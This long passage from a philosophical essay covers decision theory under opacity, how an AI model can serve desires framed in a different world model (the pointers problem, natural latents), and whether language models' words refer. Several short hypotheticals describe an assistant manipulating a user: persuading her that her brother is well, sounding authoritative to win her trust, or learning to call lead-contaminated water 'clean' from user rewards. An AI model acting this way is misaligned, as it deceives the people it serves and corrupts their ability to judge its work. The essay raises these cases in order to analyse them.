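### Finer than possible worlds

We can distinguish fresh milk from spoiled milk by dividing up the possible worlds more finely, since some worlds contain one and some the other. This won't help with Oedipus, because there is no possible world in which he marries Jocasta but not his mother. Mahtani argues that the acts, states and outcomes in a decision table are all in opaque contexts, so the words we use for them matter.

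Mahtani describes two kinds of solution. One keeps possible worlds and changes our account of names and attitudes, for example by using Chalmers's two-dimensional view. The other replaces possible worlds with something more finely divided. Mahtani thinks all the versions considered so far have difficulties.

*Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity* (List 2023) develops a solution of the second kind for degrees of belief. It starts with a set of sentences and considers the combinations of them that the person has not ruled out. A combination can't include both a sentence and its negation, but it can include "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is not a writer" if the person doesn't know that Orwell is Blair. Each combination that settles every sentence in the set then serves as a possible world, and the ordinary rules of probability apply.

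We can extend this to preferences by giving each combination a utility. For Oedipus, we need only two sentences:

| Does he marry Jocasta? | Does he marry his mother? | Possible, as far as he knows at the wedding? | Possible, once he knows the truth? | Worth to him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | yes | no | 10 |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | −1,000 |
| no | yes | yes | no | −1,000 |
| no | no | yes | yes | 0 |

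Suppose that at the wedding he thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Jocasta is his mother, perhaps because of something an oracle once told him. Jeffrey's formula then gives

Des(he marries Jocasta) = 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 8.99,

while marrying his mother is worth −1,000. When he learns the truth, the first and third rows drop out, and marrying Jocasta is worth −1,000 as well. None of the utilities in the last column has changed. He has only found out that two of the combinations were impossible.

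One drawback of this approach is that the same sentence can stand for different propositions for different people, depending on what each has ruled out. That makes it harder to say when two people want the same thing. According to List, we can still compare two people if one has ruled out everything the other has. If neither has, we can compare them using a larger set that includes every combination at least one of them considers possible.

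Other theories keep possible worlds but add a topic to each proposition. "She drinks milk" is true in the same worlds as "she drinks milk, and either it rains or it doesn't", but only the second is also about the weather. On these theories, a person can have an attitude to one and not to the other.

### Lives saved and deaths

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes. One group read about them in terms of lives saved, and another group in terms of deaths:

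| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | A one-third chance that 600 people will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | A one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people are saved, the other 400 die, so the two groups had the same options. No student answered both versions. But if the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently if they had read the other version, since 72% − 22% = 50%.

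Anyone who uses possible worlds as the objects of preference has to say that such students are inconsistent. With finer objects, we could say instead that they have two preferences that don't conflict, one about saving 200 people and one about letting 400 die.

This seems too generous. Oedipus could discover who his mother was only by finding out about his birth, but the students only had to subtract 200 from 600. List contrasts the case of Orwell and Blair with the sentences "Orwell is a writer" and "Orwell is an author". Anyone who knows English can see that these mean the same, so it seems irrational to be more confident of one than of the other. The disease problem is closer to this second case. The students presumably cared about how many people would live, and few would have insisted, after seeing both versions, that 200 survivors out of 600 are better than 400 deaths out of 600.

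So the students probably made an error, but we can't conclude that the error hid a correct preference. A student who sees both versions together may have no idea which programme to choose. In that case the wording helped to create her preference rather than distorting one she already had. Similarly, a question from his companion may have given Byrne's diner a new desire.

We can also defend the students without dividing the objects of preference more finely. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, since it doesn't mention the rest. "400 people will die" could likewise mean that at least 400 will. If the students read the sentences this way, the sure option really was better in the first version than in the second. To rule this out, an experimenter could say in both versions that exactly 200 people will live and exactly 400 will die, and change only which number comes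 first.

### Maurice's holidays

If we can always divide outcomes more finely, we can make any set of choices look consistent. Mamou (2018) explains the problem in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, using an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to going mountaineering. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences seem circular, which breaks the rule that preferences must be transitive.

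Maurice replies that staying at home isn't always the same outcome. If he turns down mountaineering to stay at home, he looks like a coward, but if he turns down Rome, he doesn't. So he has four outcomes to rank, from best to worst:

1. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome.
2. Going to Rome.
3. Going mountaineering.
4. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering.

This order is transitive. Such a reply is sometimes clearly reasonable. In an example of Amartya Sen's, a guest takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. Offered the two apples, she takes the small one, because taking the big one would leave her host with the small one. She cares about politeness as well as fruit, and we would misdescribe her if we left that out.

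But anyone whose choices went round in a circle could divide the outcomes in the same way, even if he had no reason to, and transitivity would then rule nothing out. Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Looking like a coward might be such a difference. Whether a report mentions the survivors or the dead presumably isn't, so on Broome's rule the students had only one pair of options.

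Applying Broome's rule requires deciding which preferences are rational. Followers of David Hume think that people may prefer anything to anything else, as long as their preferences are consistent. Broome argues that they can't accept his rule, and that without it the demand for consistency rules out no preferences.

An assistant might apply the rule too confidently. Suppose two cartons of milk are chemically identical, but only one has a kosher certificate. If the assistant saw no good reason to prefer either, it would treat them as the same outcome and record a Jewish customer's choices as random. Broome could answer that the customer's religion gives her a reason, but the assistant would have to know that to apply the rule correctly.

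James Dreier suggests asking Maurice instead. If Maurice cares how staying at home compares with the alternative he turned down, the outcomes are different for him. If he hadn't noticed the circle, or doesn't care about it, his preferences are irrational. More precisely, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he would rather stay at home, having turned down Rome, or go mountaineering. Maurice could never face that choice, but he can have an opinion about it.

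Mamou objects that Dreier's question can miss the real reason for a choice. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but her reason is that she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. The outcome we should divide is therefore going to Rome, but Dreier's question is about staying at home. If we asked about every possible division, she would have to compare a great many imaginary options before we accepted that she was rational. Mamou concludes that decision theory can't determine how to describe a person's options, and that we need a separate theory of how people represent them. In ordinary life, asking Mauricette why she didn't go to Rome would usually be enough.

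### What does it cost to ask?

A system that collects people's preferences needs a rule for when two answers are about the same thing. If it divides outcomes too coarsely, it will combine answers that it should keep apart. For example, pooling the two versions of the disease problem would show that about 47 per cent of people chose the sure option. The system might then report that opinion was almost evenly divided, although there was a large majority under each wording. It would also have to record Oedipus's two attitudes to one marriage as a contradiction, or average them into mild dislike.

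Dividing the objects of preference too finely makes the number of questions grow very quickly. Ten features that an outcome can either have or lack give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes, and 523,776 pairs to compare. If the system also treats each wording as a separate object, it can't apply an answer to one question to the same question in other words. It could never detect that someone had contradicted herself, so it would have no basis for checking whether she had misunderstood.

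The way we refer to people matters too. Economists often use the principle that one plan is better than another if it gives somebody better prospects and nobody worse ones. Mahtani argues that this is incoherent as it stands, because a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to her. Suppose one plan gives Ann and Bob 4 each, and another tosses a coin and gives 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Ann and Bob each have prospects of 0.5 × 10 = 5 under the second plan, so it seems better for both. But if we refer to them as "the winner" and "the loser", the second plan is worse for the loser, who gets 0 instead of 4.

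In practice, a system could start with coarse outcomes and divide one when a person's answers seem to conflict. It could then tell her that the two descriptions fit the same thing and see what she says:

- The customer who buys kosher milk already knows that the cartons are chemically the same, and still wants the one with the certificate. The system should treat them as different outcomes.
- Oedipus would stop wanting to marry Jocasta. The system should keep his old answer as evidence of what he believed, and not as a reason to go ahead with the wedding.
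- A student who had answered both versions of the disease problem would probably want to change one of her answers. The system can't tell in advance which.

The system still has to word the new question somehow, and that wording could also influence the student. It could at least give both numbers for each option, so that the sure option reads "200 people live and 400 die". If she then finds the choice difficult, neither of her first two answers was a good guide to what she wanted.

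## How can one agent serve another's desires when their world models differ?

Even if a system words its questions carefully, it may be unable to use the answers, because it may divide up the world differently from the person answering. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to help her brother get over his depression. She thinks of depression as a single condition that causes his bad nights, tiredness and low mood. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that keep each other going: he sleeps badly, so he is tired, so he stays at home, so his mood sinks, so he sleeps badly. The assistant has learned this second model in great detail and has far more information about her brother's troubles than she does, but nothing in its model represents the single condition she wants him to overcome.

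### The pointers problem

Depression is a latent variable in the woman's model, which means she infers it from what she observes and never observes it directly. Intelligence is a standard example in statistics. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and a model can explain this by supposing that one hidden quantity affects all the scores. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026) points out that even a ball is latent in this sense, because light reaches a toddler's eyes and she infers from it that there is a ball in front of her.

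Most of what people want concerns variables like these. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this makes it hard to say what an AI should be learning when it learns someone's values. Wentworth imagines an ideally rational person who has a causal model of the world and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Her utility function takes latent variables as its inputs, and two things are true of them:

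- She cares about their real values and not just her estimates. If a friend went missing ten years ago, she may want him to be living happily somewhere, even though she will never find out.
- They belong to her model, and there may be nothing in the world that matches them. She may want the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy.

The pointers problem is to say what the variables in one agent's world model correspond to, in the world or in another agent's model, and what "correspond" means here. Without an answer, it isn't clear what it would mean for an assistant to learn that agent's values. Wentworth compares this to an AI that is supposed to imitate a text-search program but has no access to text.

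Asking her doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows her pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that seldom makes the news. None of the pictures show it, so she ranks that world as high as a similar one without the genocide. When mass graves do appear in a picture, it usually comes from a news report, and she ranks that world low. The AI could conclude that she wants mass killings kept out of the news. (The mistake resembles the one the cleaning robot made with an observation-based utility.)

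The AI could ask her to rank its possible actions instead. But she can't work out all of an action's consequences, and some of her beliefs about the action may be false. It might also involve something she has no concept of, just as a medieval farmer had no concept of genetic engineering.

The assistant's designers can improve its model, but they can't choose the woman's. If the assistant plans with her model, it takes over her mistakes. If she thinks a holiday cures depression, for example, it would book one for her brother. If it plans with its own model, it can predict what will happen to him, but it has no variable for what she wants to change.

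### Translating her concept

The assistant could look for a translation of her desire into the terms of its own world model. It might count her brother as depressed whenever he has at least five of nine symptoms, and then try to bring the number below five. In ordinary cases this would probably agree with what she would say. But other translations would agree just as well, such as one that gives low mood more weight than poor appetite. The translations give different answers about whether he is depressed if he starts to eat, sleep and work normally again but still takes no pleasure in anything.

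There may also be no good translation of a person's desire into the assistant's world model, and then the assistant shouldn't simply use the least bad one. Suppose a woman wants to please the ghosts of her ancestors. The things in the assistant's model that best predict when she reports an unhappy ghost might be draughts and creaking floorboards. An assistant that settled for this translation would insulate her loft to try to please her ancestors.

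We can start from the woman's side instead. She may not understand the assistant's model, but she can have beliefs about how reliable it is. Let D be whether her brother is depressed, as she conceives of it, let H be her own estimate of D, and let A be the assistant's. She might think that

P(H = D) = 0.7 and P(A = D) = 0.9.

She would then trust the assistant's judgement over her own. On this proposal, the assistant should pursue her values using models that she believes track what she cares about. The assistant doesn't need a variable called "depression". A psychiatrist might think only in terms of linked symptoms, and the woman could still believe that the psychiatrist can tell better than she can whether her brother has recovered.

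A should match D rather than H, because an assistant that aimed to agree with her estimate could succeed by persuading her that her brother was well, whether or not he was.

Burge's patient defers to doctors about what "arthritis" means, whereas the woman defers to the psychiatrist only about whether her brother has a certain condition, and her own standards determine whether the psychiatrist is a good guide to it. If psychiatrists decided to count ordinary grief as depression, someone who simply deferred to them about the word would accept the change. But the woman may think the new definition fits what she cares about less well than the old one, and if so, the assistant should keep to the old one.

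Tracking seems better than translation because it lets the assistant use what it has learned without letting it decide what she meant. But she may trust the wrong expert, and an assistant that tried to raise her P(A = D) could do so by sounding authoritative. The assistant should therefore use her trust to help choose a model, but shouldn't make increasing that trust a goal.

She may also have no idea what would count as tracking in an unfamiliar case. She could then judge the assistant's plans directly. If it suggests that her brother see a sleep specialist and start playing football again, she can approve the plan without deciding whether the result would count as the end of his depression.

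For someone whose whole moral outlook rests on pleasing her ancestors, even this may not be enough. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she might go on lighting incense because she valued the custom, or she might give it up. She might not trust her first reaction. The assistant could help her think it over, but it would be wrong to treat whatever she did next as what she had wanted all along.

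### When a translation has to exist

Some variables are much easier to translate than others. A tree, for instance, is a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells us a lot about the next. *The Pointers Problem* suggests that even an alien with a very different model would notice this. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) try to say exactly when one agent can be sure that another has a counterpart to one of its variables.

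Call the woman's latent variable Λ_W and the assistant's Λ_A, and let X₁ and X₂ be two things that both of them can observe. The theorem uses three conditions:

1. Shared predictions. The two models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
2. Mediation. In each model, the latent variable accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. If we know its value, learning X₁ doesn't help us to predict X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
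3. Redundancy. X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ_W, and so is X₂ alone.

A variable that meets the second and third conditions is a natural latent. If the first two conditions hold and Λ_W is natural, then Λ_W is a function of Λ_A, so anyone who knows the value of the assistant's variable can in principle work out the value of hers. This holds for any variable the assistant uses that satisfies mediation. If both variables are natural, each is a function of the other.

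Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with 1,000 rolls of a biased die. To keep the numbers simple, suppose every die is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six half the time. Let X₁ be the first 500 rolls and X₂ the second 500. A fair die will give about 83 sixes in each batch and a loaded one about 250, and these counts rarely vary by more than about 30. We can therefore tell almost for certain from either batch whether the die is loaded, so redundancy holds. Once we know whether it is loaded, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second, so mediation holds.

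Suppose the woman thinks of dice as fair or loaded, while the assistant's model records only where the weight sits inside the die. Given mediation, each position of the weight must correspond to exactly one of "fair" and "loaded", so the assistant can translate between the two models. If a position were compatible with both, an assistant that knew the position would still learn something from the first batch, because a lot of sixes would lead it to expect a lot more in the second. The position would then not account for everything the batches have in common, which contradicts mediation.

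The redundancy condition is also necessary. The assistant's variable might be a complete record of the first 500 rolls, X₁. That satisfies mediation, since X₁ accounts for whatever X₂ has in common with it. But the woman's variable is a function of this record only if it can be worked out from the first batch alone. The same argument applies to the second batch.

The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and we want to know whether most of the first batch were heads. After seeing the second batch, we have on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, where one bit is our uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about twice that, or 0.12 bits.

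This is an advance on hoping that two models will match. An earlier theorem by Wentworth required infinitely many variables, so it was hard to see what it implied about ordinary things like windows, of which there are only finitely many. The new one requires only two. But it proves only that a translation exists, and the agents still have to find it. It also depends on the agents making the same predictions, so it helps with one half of the dilemma only where the other half doesn't arise. If the woman expects a holiday to cure her brother and the assistant doesn't, the theorem doesn't apply to any observations on which they disagree.

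### Notebooks at an information desk

Natural latents deal with one variable at a time, but a person's concepts overlap. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers whole systems of concepts. *Condensation* illustrates the theory with an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible.

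Suppose that explaining fluid mechanics takes 50 pages and explaining population growth takes 40, and that both also need the same 30 pages on differential equations:

| How the notebooks are organised | Pages fetched for fluid mechanics | Pages fetched for population growth | Pages fetched for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The equations are copied into both notebooks | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Everything is in one notebook | 120 | 120 | 120 |
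| The equations have their own notebook, with both tags | 80 | 70 | 120 |

The last arrangement is never worse than the others, whatever the visitor asks. It also treats differential equations as a separate subject, as a mathematician would. The notebooks stand for latent variables in Eisenstat's theory. Eisenstat proves that if two systems of latent variables both score close to the best possible on the same questions, they approximately correspond to each other.

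The result depends on which questions the agents want to answer. *Condensation* reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective and wants a theory of what agents can share without assuming one correct way to represent the world. This seems promising for desires, because an assistant could start from the questions the woman cares about. But if it has learned to forecast hospital admissions, it has organised its information to answer different questions, and the theorem doesn't imply that the way it does so will match hers.

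Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately, and the theory ignores how long the clerks take to work out an answer. The woman's concepts may also be badly organised. If "depression" is a poor way to organise what she has noticed about her brother, a well-organised system may have no similar concept.

### How many of the things people value are like this?

Temperature is the best example of a natural latent. Any sizeable part of a gas in a closed container shows the temperature of the whole, and two distant parts have almost nothing else in common. The things in the woman's requests do less well:

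| Variable | Two things to observe | Does either reveal it on its own? | Does it account for all they have in common? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature of a gas | Two distant parts of the gas | Almost exactly | Almost |
| Whether a die is loaded | Two batches of 500 rolls | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Whether her brother is depressed | His sleep and his mood | No, he may be sleeping badly because of a new baby | No, bad sleep can lower his mood directly |
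| Whether her daughter Ruth is happy | Ruth's letters and her phone calls | No, she may be putting on a brave face | No, she may tell the same story in both |
| Whether the water has lead in it | How it looks in the morning and at night | No, lead is invisible | No, sediment clouds it at both times |

Other observations might work better. Two laboratory tests would each reveal the lead, and a year of Ruth's diary would reveal more about her happiness than a letter. The die example also failed until we grouped the rolls, because a single six is very weak evidence. So a variable that fails with one pair of observations may still be natural. But somebody has to choose the observations, and the theorem assumes that the two agents already agree on them.

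*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs, biased coins and trees as examples while hardly ever mentioning friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes a list of concepts for testing the mathematics, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. The second post, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, calls natural latents "kind of finicky" to find because the conditions are strict, but says that a wide range of minds should share any that exist.

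Readers of *A Test Suite for Concepts* suggested some harder cases. Chairs come in very different shapes and may have in common only that one person can sit on them. Honesty is harder still. An ant trap deceives ants, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest. Waving a white flag to lure an enemy closer seems dishonest in a way that an ambush doesn't, though both deceive the enemy. One reader suggested that "dishonest" includes a judgement that the behaviour is bad. If so, an agent that didn't share the judgement might predict everything people do and still have no reason to group these cases as we do.

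If we relaxed the conditions enough for chairs and honesty to satisfy them, many other patterns would satisfy them too. Which of these patterns a mind noticed would depend on how it was built and what it was trying to do, so the theorem would no longer guarantee that the assistant had a counterpart to the woman's particular concept.

There is evidence that minds converge on similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what it could refer to. Neural networks also seem to contain representations of many human concepts, and people have successfully merged separately trained networks. However, these networks learned mostly from photographs that people took and text that people wrote. People who photograph or write about cars have already picked them out as worth attention. Two networks could therefore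 arrive at the same concept of a car because both learned from people who had it, and a network trained only on simulations of proteins might have no such concept.

This weakens the case for thinking that any intelligent system would share our concepts. It matters less for an assistant that has learned from human data, because that data is full of the woman's concepts, including some that no theorem covers. This doesn't settle whether a language model's words refer to the same things as hers. The overlap in concepts also depends on the training, and a developer who changed the data could lose it without noticing.

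### Newman's problem

Without shared observations, structure alone isn't enough to match the two models. If the woman's model has one thing causing three others, the assistant could look for the same arrangement in its own, but this method faces a difficulty known as Newman's problem, after the mathematician Max Newman.

Suppose that all we know about a woman's model is that it contains two kinds of thing, F and G. Every F is a G, at least one thing is an F, and at least one G is not an F. She wants there to be more Fs. The Fs could be poodles and the Gs dogs, or they could be tulips and flowers. The groups don't have to be sensible ones. Even in a world with only three objects, we can assign them to F and G in 12 ways that fit the description.

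Adding more detail of the same sort doesn't solve the problem. Chalmers explains in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality* that if every term gets its reference only from its role in a theory, the whole theory reduces to a claim in purely logical terms. Any world with enough things in it will make that claim true in countless ways. So something outside the theory must fix what at least some of the terms refer to.

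David Lewis proposed that some things are more natural than others, and that words tend to refer to the more natural candidates. This would explain why "gold" refers to the element and not to gold-or-fool's-gold. Natural latents could play a similar role, with the statistics determining which candidates are natural. Chalmers objects that people who know the facts already judge that "gold" refers to the element, so naturalness seems to matter because those people care about naturalness. If naturalness could overrule their considered judgement, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders.

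The same objection applies to an assistant that replaced "depression" with whichever nearby variable had the best statistics. If the woman, fully informed, would say that variable isn't what she was worried about, the assistant has replaced her concern with a different one. Naturalness can reasonably decide between candidates she would accept equally.

Newman's problem doesn't refute the theorem about natural latents, because the theorem relies on more than structure. It assumes that the two agents observe the same X₁ and X₂, which ties their models to the same part of the world. Oscar and his twin have different liquids in their rivers, but they make the same predictions about them, and their models have the same structure. If we matched their models by structure alone, we would pair Oscar's "water" with his twin's and bring Oscar the wrong liquid.

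### What externalism adds

The pointers problem partly restates the externalist's question. Both concern what connects something in a person's head to something in the world, and in both cases what is in the head may not be enough to determine the connection. But *The Pointers Problem* assumes that the inputs to a person's values make sense only within her own model, which an externalist would reject. It even calls talk of her values "actually being satisfied" a type error, like giving a program the wrong kind of input.

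One agent can serve many of another's desires even when their world models differ, because a desire can have a definite object even when the person's theory of that object is badly mistaken. In 1750, well-informed people thought that water was an element, and their model had no place for hydrogen. According to externalists, they still wanted H2O when they asked for water, because that was the liquid they had been drinking and talking about. A helper with modern chemistry could have used its own model and still brought them what they wanted.

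Externalism helps less with depression. The woman has been in contact with her brother's bad nights, tiredness and low mood, and with the way each worsens the others. Contact alone doesn't show which of these, or which combination, her word "depression" refers to, which is the disjunction problem again. Doctors' usage narrows the options, but doctors disagree, and she may not want to follow them.

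Unlike the philosopher, the assistant also has to act. It can start with whatever would improve all the linked conditions, since if her brother sleeps well, has energy and enjoys his life again, he will have recovered on any reasonable translation. If a treatment would help with some of his problems but make others worse, such as a drug that lifts his mood but ruins his sleep, the assistant needs to know more about what she meant. Her brother would be the one taking the drug, so he should decide.

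## Do a language model's words for what people want refer to the same things?

A language model assistant writes, "I've booked a plumber to check your family's water." The woman reading this will take "water" to refer to the liquid in her pipes. If the word doesn't refer to anything, the message is neither true nor false. She could still treat it as a sign that a plumber is coming, as she treats dark clouds as a sign of rain, but the assistant would not have told her anything.

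### An octopus and some ants

Some philosophers and linguists think that a model's words can't refer, for roughly this reason:

1. A model trained only on text receives nothing but strings of symbols.
2. The way symbols are arranged doesn't determine what they stand for.
3. So nothing in the model's training could connect "water" with water.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch recounts a well-known illustration by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which a superintelligent octopus learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It may imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly, but it has never been ashore and can't connect the word with coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what "coconut" means.

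Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, reply with a different comparison. Some ants at a picnic happen to form the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a friend the same words. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Peano, even though it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

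Suppose Luke knows of Peano only from a one-sentence article that mistakenly credits him with something Gödel did. Luke couldn't tell the two apart, but when he writes "Peano" in a message, he still refers to Peano, because the people he got the name from used it for Peano, and so did the people they got it from. People refer to Aristotle, and to elms they can't recognise, in the same way. The text in a model's training data has this kind of history too, since people who drank water and washed in it wrote that text. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough to make a model's "water" refer to water, even if the model could never discover the history. They claim only that a lack of contact with water is a bad reason to deny that the model's word refers to it, not that they have proved it does.

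Many current models also learn from pictures, so the first step isn't true of them. But a photograph of H2O looks just like a photograph of XYZ. If such a model's "water" refers to H2O, that is because H2O is the liquid people photographed and wrote about, so what its words refer to depends on their history too.

Mandelkern and Linzen end their paper with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would agree that he is talking about the outside world. The comparison helps their case less than it seems to, because Izzy is a person who wants to get out, and we readily assume that he means to use words as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even the slight, unreflective intention to use words this way that we ascribe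 to small children.

### Picking up a word without meaning to

Koch argues that a language model's words can refer to the same things as ours even if the model doesn't intend to use them as we do. On Saul Kripke's theory of names, somebody first gives a thing a name, and other people pass the name on. Kripke required each hearer to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, because someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new use. Koch thinks the purpose of this requirement is to keep the use of the name continuous, and that other things can do this too. In a model, pre-training does it. The model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, so it goes on using words as the texts use them. Koch extends the argument from names to words for kinds, such as "water" and "money". The conclusion is about what the words refer to, not whether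 the model means anything by them.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training uses the texts only as data on which words tend to follow which, not as sentences about anything. Someone who counted how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy would be using the books in much the same way. According to the paper, a model's words refer because its designers intended it to give true answers and succeeded. A thermostat has no intentions either, but its display can be true because somebody designed it to show the temperature.

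The article relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works. This is weak evidence, and ChatGPT also wrote, in the exchanges the article reprints, that its words inherit their reference from human sources. The comparison with counting isn't quite fair, because someone who counts words doesn't then use them to answer questions. Designers' intentions are also very general. Nobody at the company thought about elms in particular, so if the model's "elm" refers to elms and not beeches, the texts must help determine that. The article partly accepts this, since it says that an accidental duplicate of a model, which had never learned from human writing, would not state truths. The two views would probably differ on a model whose designers wanted only convincing prose and didn't care whether it was true.

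Koch's argument is less secure for models trained further after pre-training. Suppose users reward the assistant for writing "your water is clean" whenever their tap water looks clear, and it starts to call water with lead in it clean. This wouldn't immediately change what the word refers to, just as a plumber who calls such water clean is making a mistake with the ordinary word. But Koch grants that developers could train a system to depart from human usage. If the new use became settled, the assistant's "clean" might come to mean "clear", as Oscar's "water" may come to refer to XYZ after years on Twin Earth.

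A model also learns from many communities, which may use the same word for different things. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a model that writes "Kim won't eat the kiwi". The surrounding words usually show whether "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird, and the model's internal representation of the word may too, since models tend to represent different senses of a word differently. But "add the chicory to the salad" fits both the plant called chicory in Britain and the one called chicory in America, so there may be no fact about which plant the model's word refers to.

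### What each view needs from training

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five positions and defends a sixth. The table adds the view about designers:

| View | What has to be true of the model's training |
| --- | --- |
| Models have no meaning at all | Learning to predict words can't produce anything more than patterns of words |
| Words have meaning only through their relations to other words | The model learns, for instance, that buying a car is buying a vehicle |
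| Words refer by matching structure | The model's concepts end up organised like the things they stand for, and the model uses this organisation |
| Words refer through their history | People whose words referred wrote the texts, and training passed their usage on |
| Only chatbots' words refer | People also gave the model feedback in conversation |
| Søgaard's view | Both structure and history contribute, perhaps more of one for colours and more of the other for names |
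| Words refer because of the designers | The designers aimed at true answers and succeeded |

There is good evidence that models' concepts have a familiar structure. Researchers have matched the words of two languages without a dictionary by comparing how each language's words are arranged in a model. They have matched language models to image models in a similar way. Søgaard calls this weak reference because it connects words to another representation of the world, not to the world itself. Weak reference wouldn't settle whether a model's "water" refers to H2O or XYZ, since matching by structure can't distinguish them.

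Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots' words refer by imagining a model already so good at conversation that the feedback changes nothing. The files before and after the feedback are identical, yet the view implies that only the second one's words refer, and the same goes for every copy of each. Søgaard finds this absurd. Externalists can't reject the view on that ground alone, since they think the words of Oscar and his twin differ in reference even though the two are internally identical. They could object instead that both files were produced by training on the same human writing, so it isn't clear why the words would refer only after the feedback.

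Søgaard's best case against relying on history alone involves two models that learned from the same text. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one does so because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". The first seems to understand more. The second model's "door" could still refer to doors, since Luke understands very little about Peano and still refers to him. But if Benny paints a fence, the second model may output that he painted a door.

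### Is content to be found inside the network?

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that we shouldn't expect to find out what an AI system's outputs are about by studying its internal workings alone. They describe Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit rates her a high risk. She asks what makes its output a statement about her credit, and the bank shows her thousands of connections between artificial neurons. Looking for the answer in those connections is like examining the molecules of a dollar bill to find out why it is worth a dollar.

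SmartCredit's programmers labelled old cases "high risk" or "low risk", scored the network on how well it matched the labels, and adjusted it to improve the score. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training ties the network's output to the property of being high risk, much as a naming ceremony ties a name to a baby.

The disjunction problem arises again here. Suppose a programmer mistakenly labels three reliable borrowers "high risk" and trains a model on the labels. If the model's output refers to what the labelled cases have in common, it means "high risk, or one of those three", but if it refers to what the programmer had in mind, it means "high risk". Similarly, someone who labels photographs of tap water "clean" will include some water that contains lead. The labelled photographs all show water that looks clear, but she meant to mark clean water.

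Cappelen and Dever choose between such readings by asking which would give the system's users the most knowledge. For the photographs, this might favour "looks clear", since the system can't detect lead in the water. That would be an accurate label for the output, but it isn't what the woman wanted to know.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more hopeful about looking inside. Researchers can already find activity in a network that goes with particular concepts. But if the concepts of lead and water are active in the assistant, it might believe that there is lead in the water, or it might be trying to put some there. Chalmers therefore wants researchers to identify a system's attitudes as well as its concepts. The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of what the system takes to be true, how probable it thinks things are, and what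 its goals are. (Chalmers uses these terms loosely enough to cover a thermostat, so the project doesn't depend on whether AI systems have minds.)

Evidence of what a state inside a network represents can come from what the state normally occurs with and from what effects it has. Researchers used both kinds of evidence on a network trained to play the board game Othello. They trained a probe, a simple program that identified which squares held black or white pieces from the network's activity. Then they altered the activity so that a black piece on one square registered as white, and the network made moves that suited the altered board. If the probe had only picked up a coincidence, altering the activity would probably not have changed the moves in this way.

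Probes are less useful for identifying goals. To train one, researchers need examples for which they know the right answer. They know where the pieces are in a game of Othello, but they don't know in advance what goals a network has. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to goals without independent information about them.

Chalmers also replies to the externalist that researchers can either include facts about a system's surroundings when they interpret it, or settle for narrow content and write "the clear liquid around here" in the log instead of "water". Narrow content is usually enough to predict what an assistant will do. The dispute with Cappelen and Dever is therefore smaller than it looks, because we can use a word's history to work out what it refers to and the network's workings to explain what makes the assistant act.

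### When a model uses a concept that people lack

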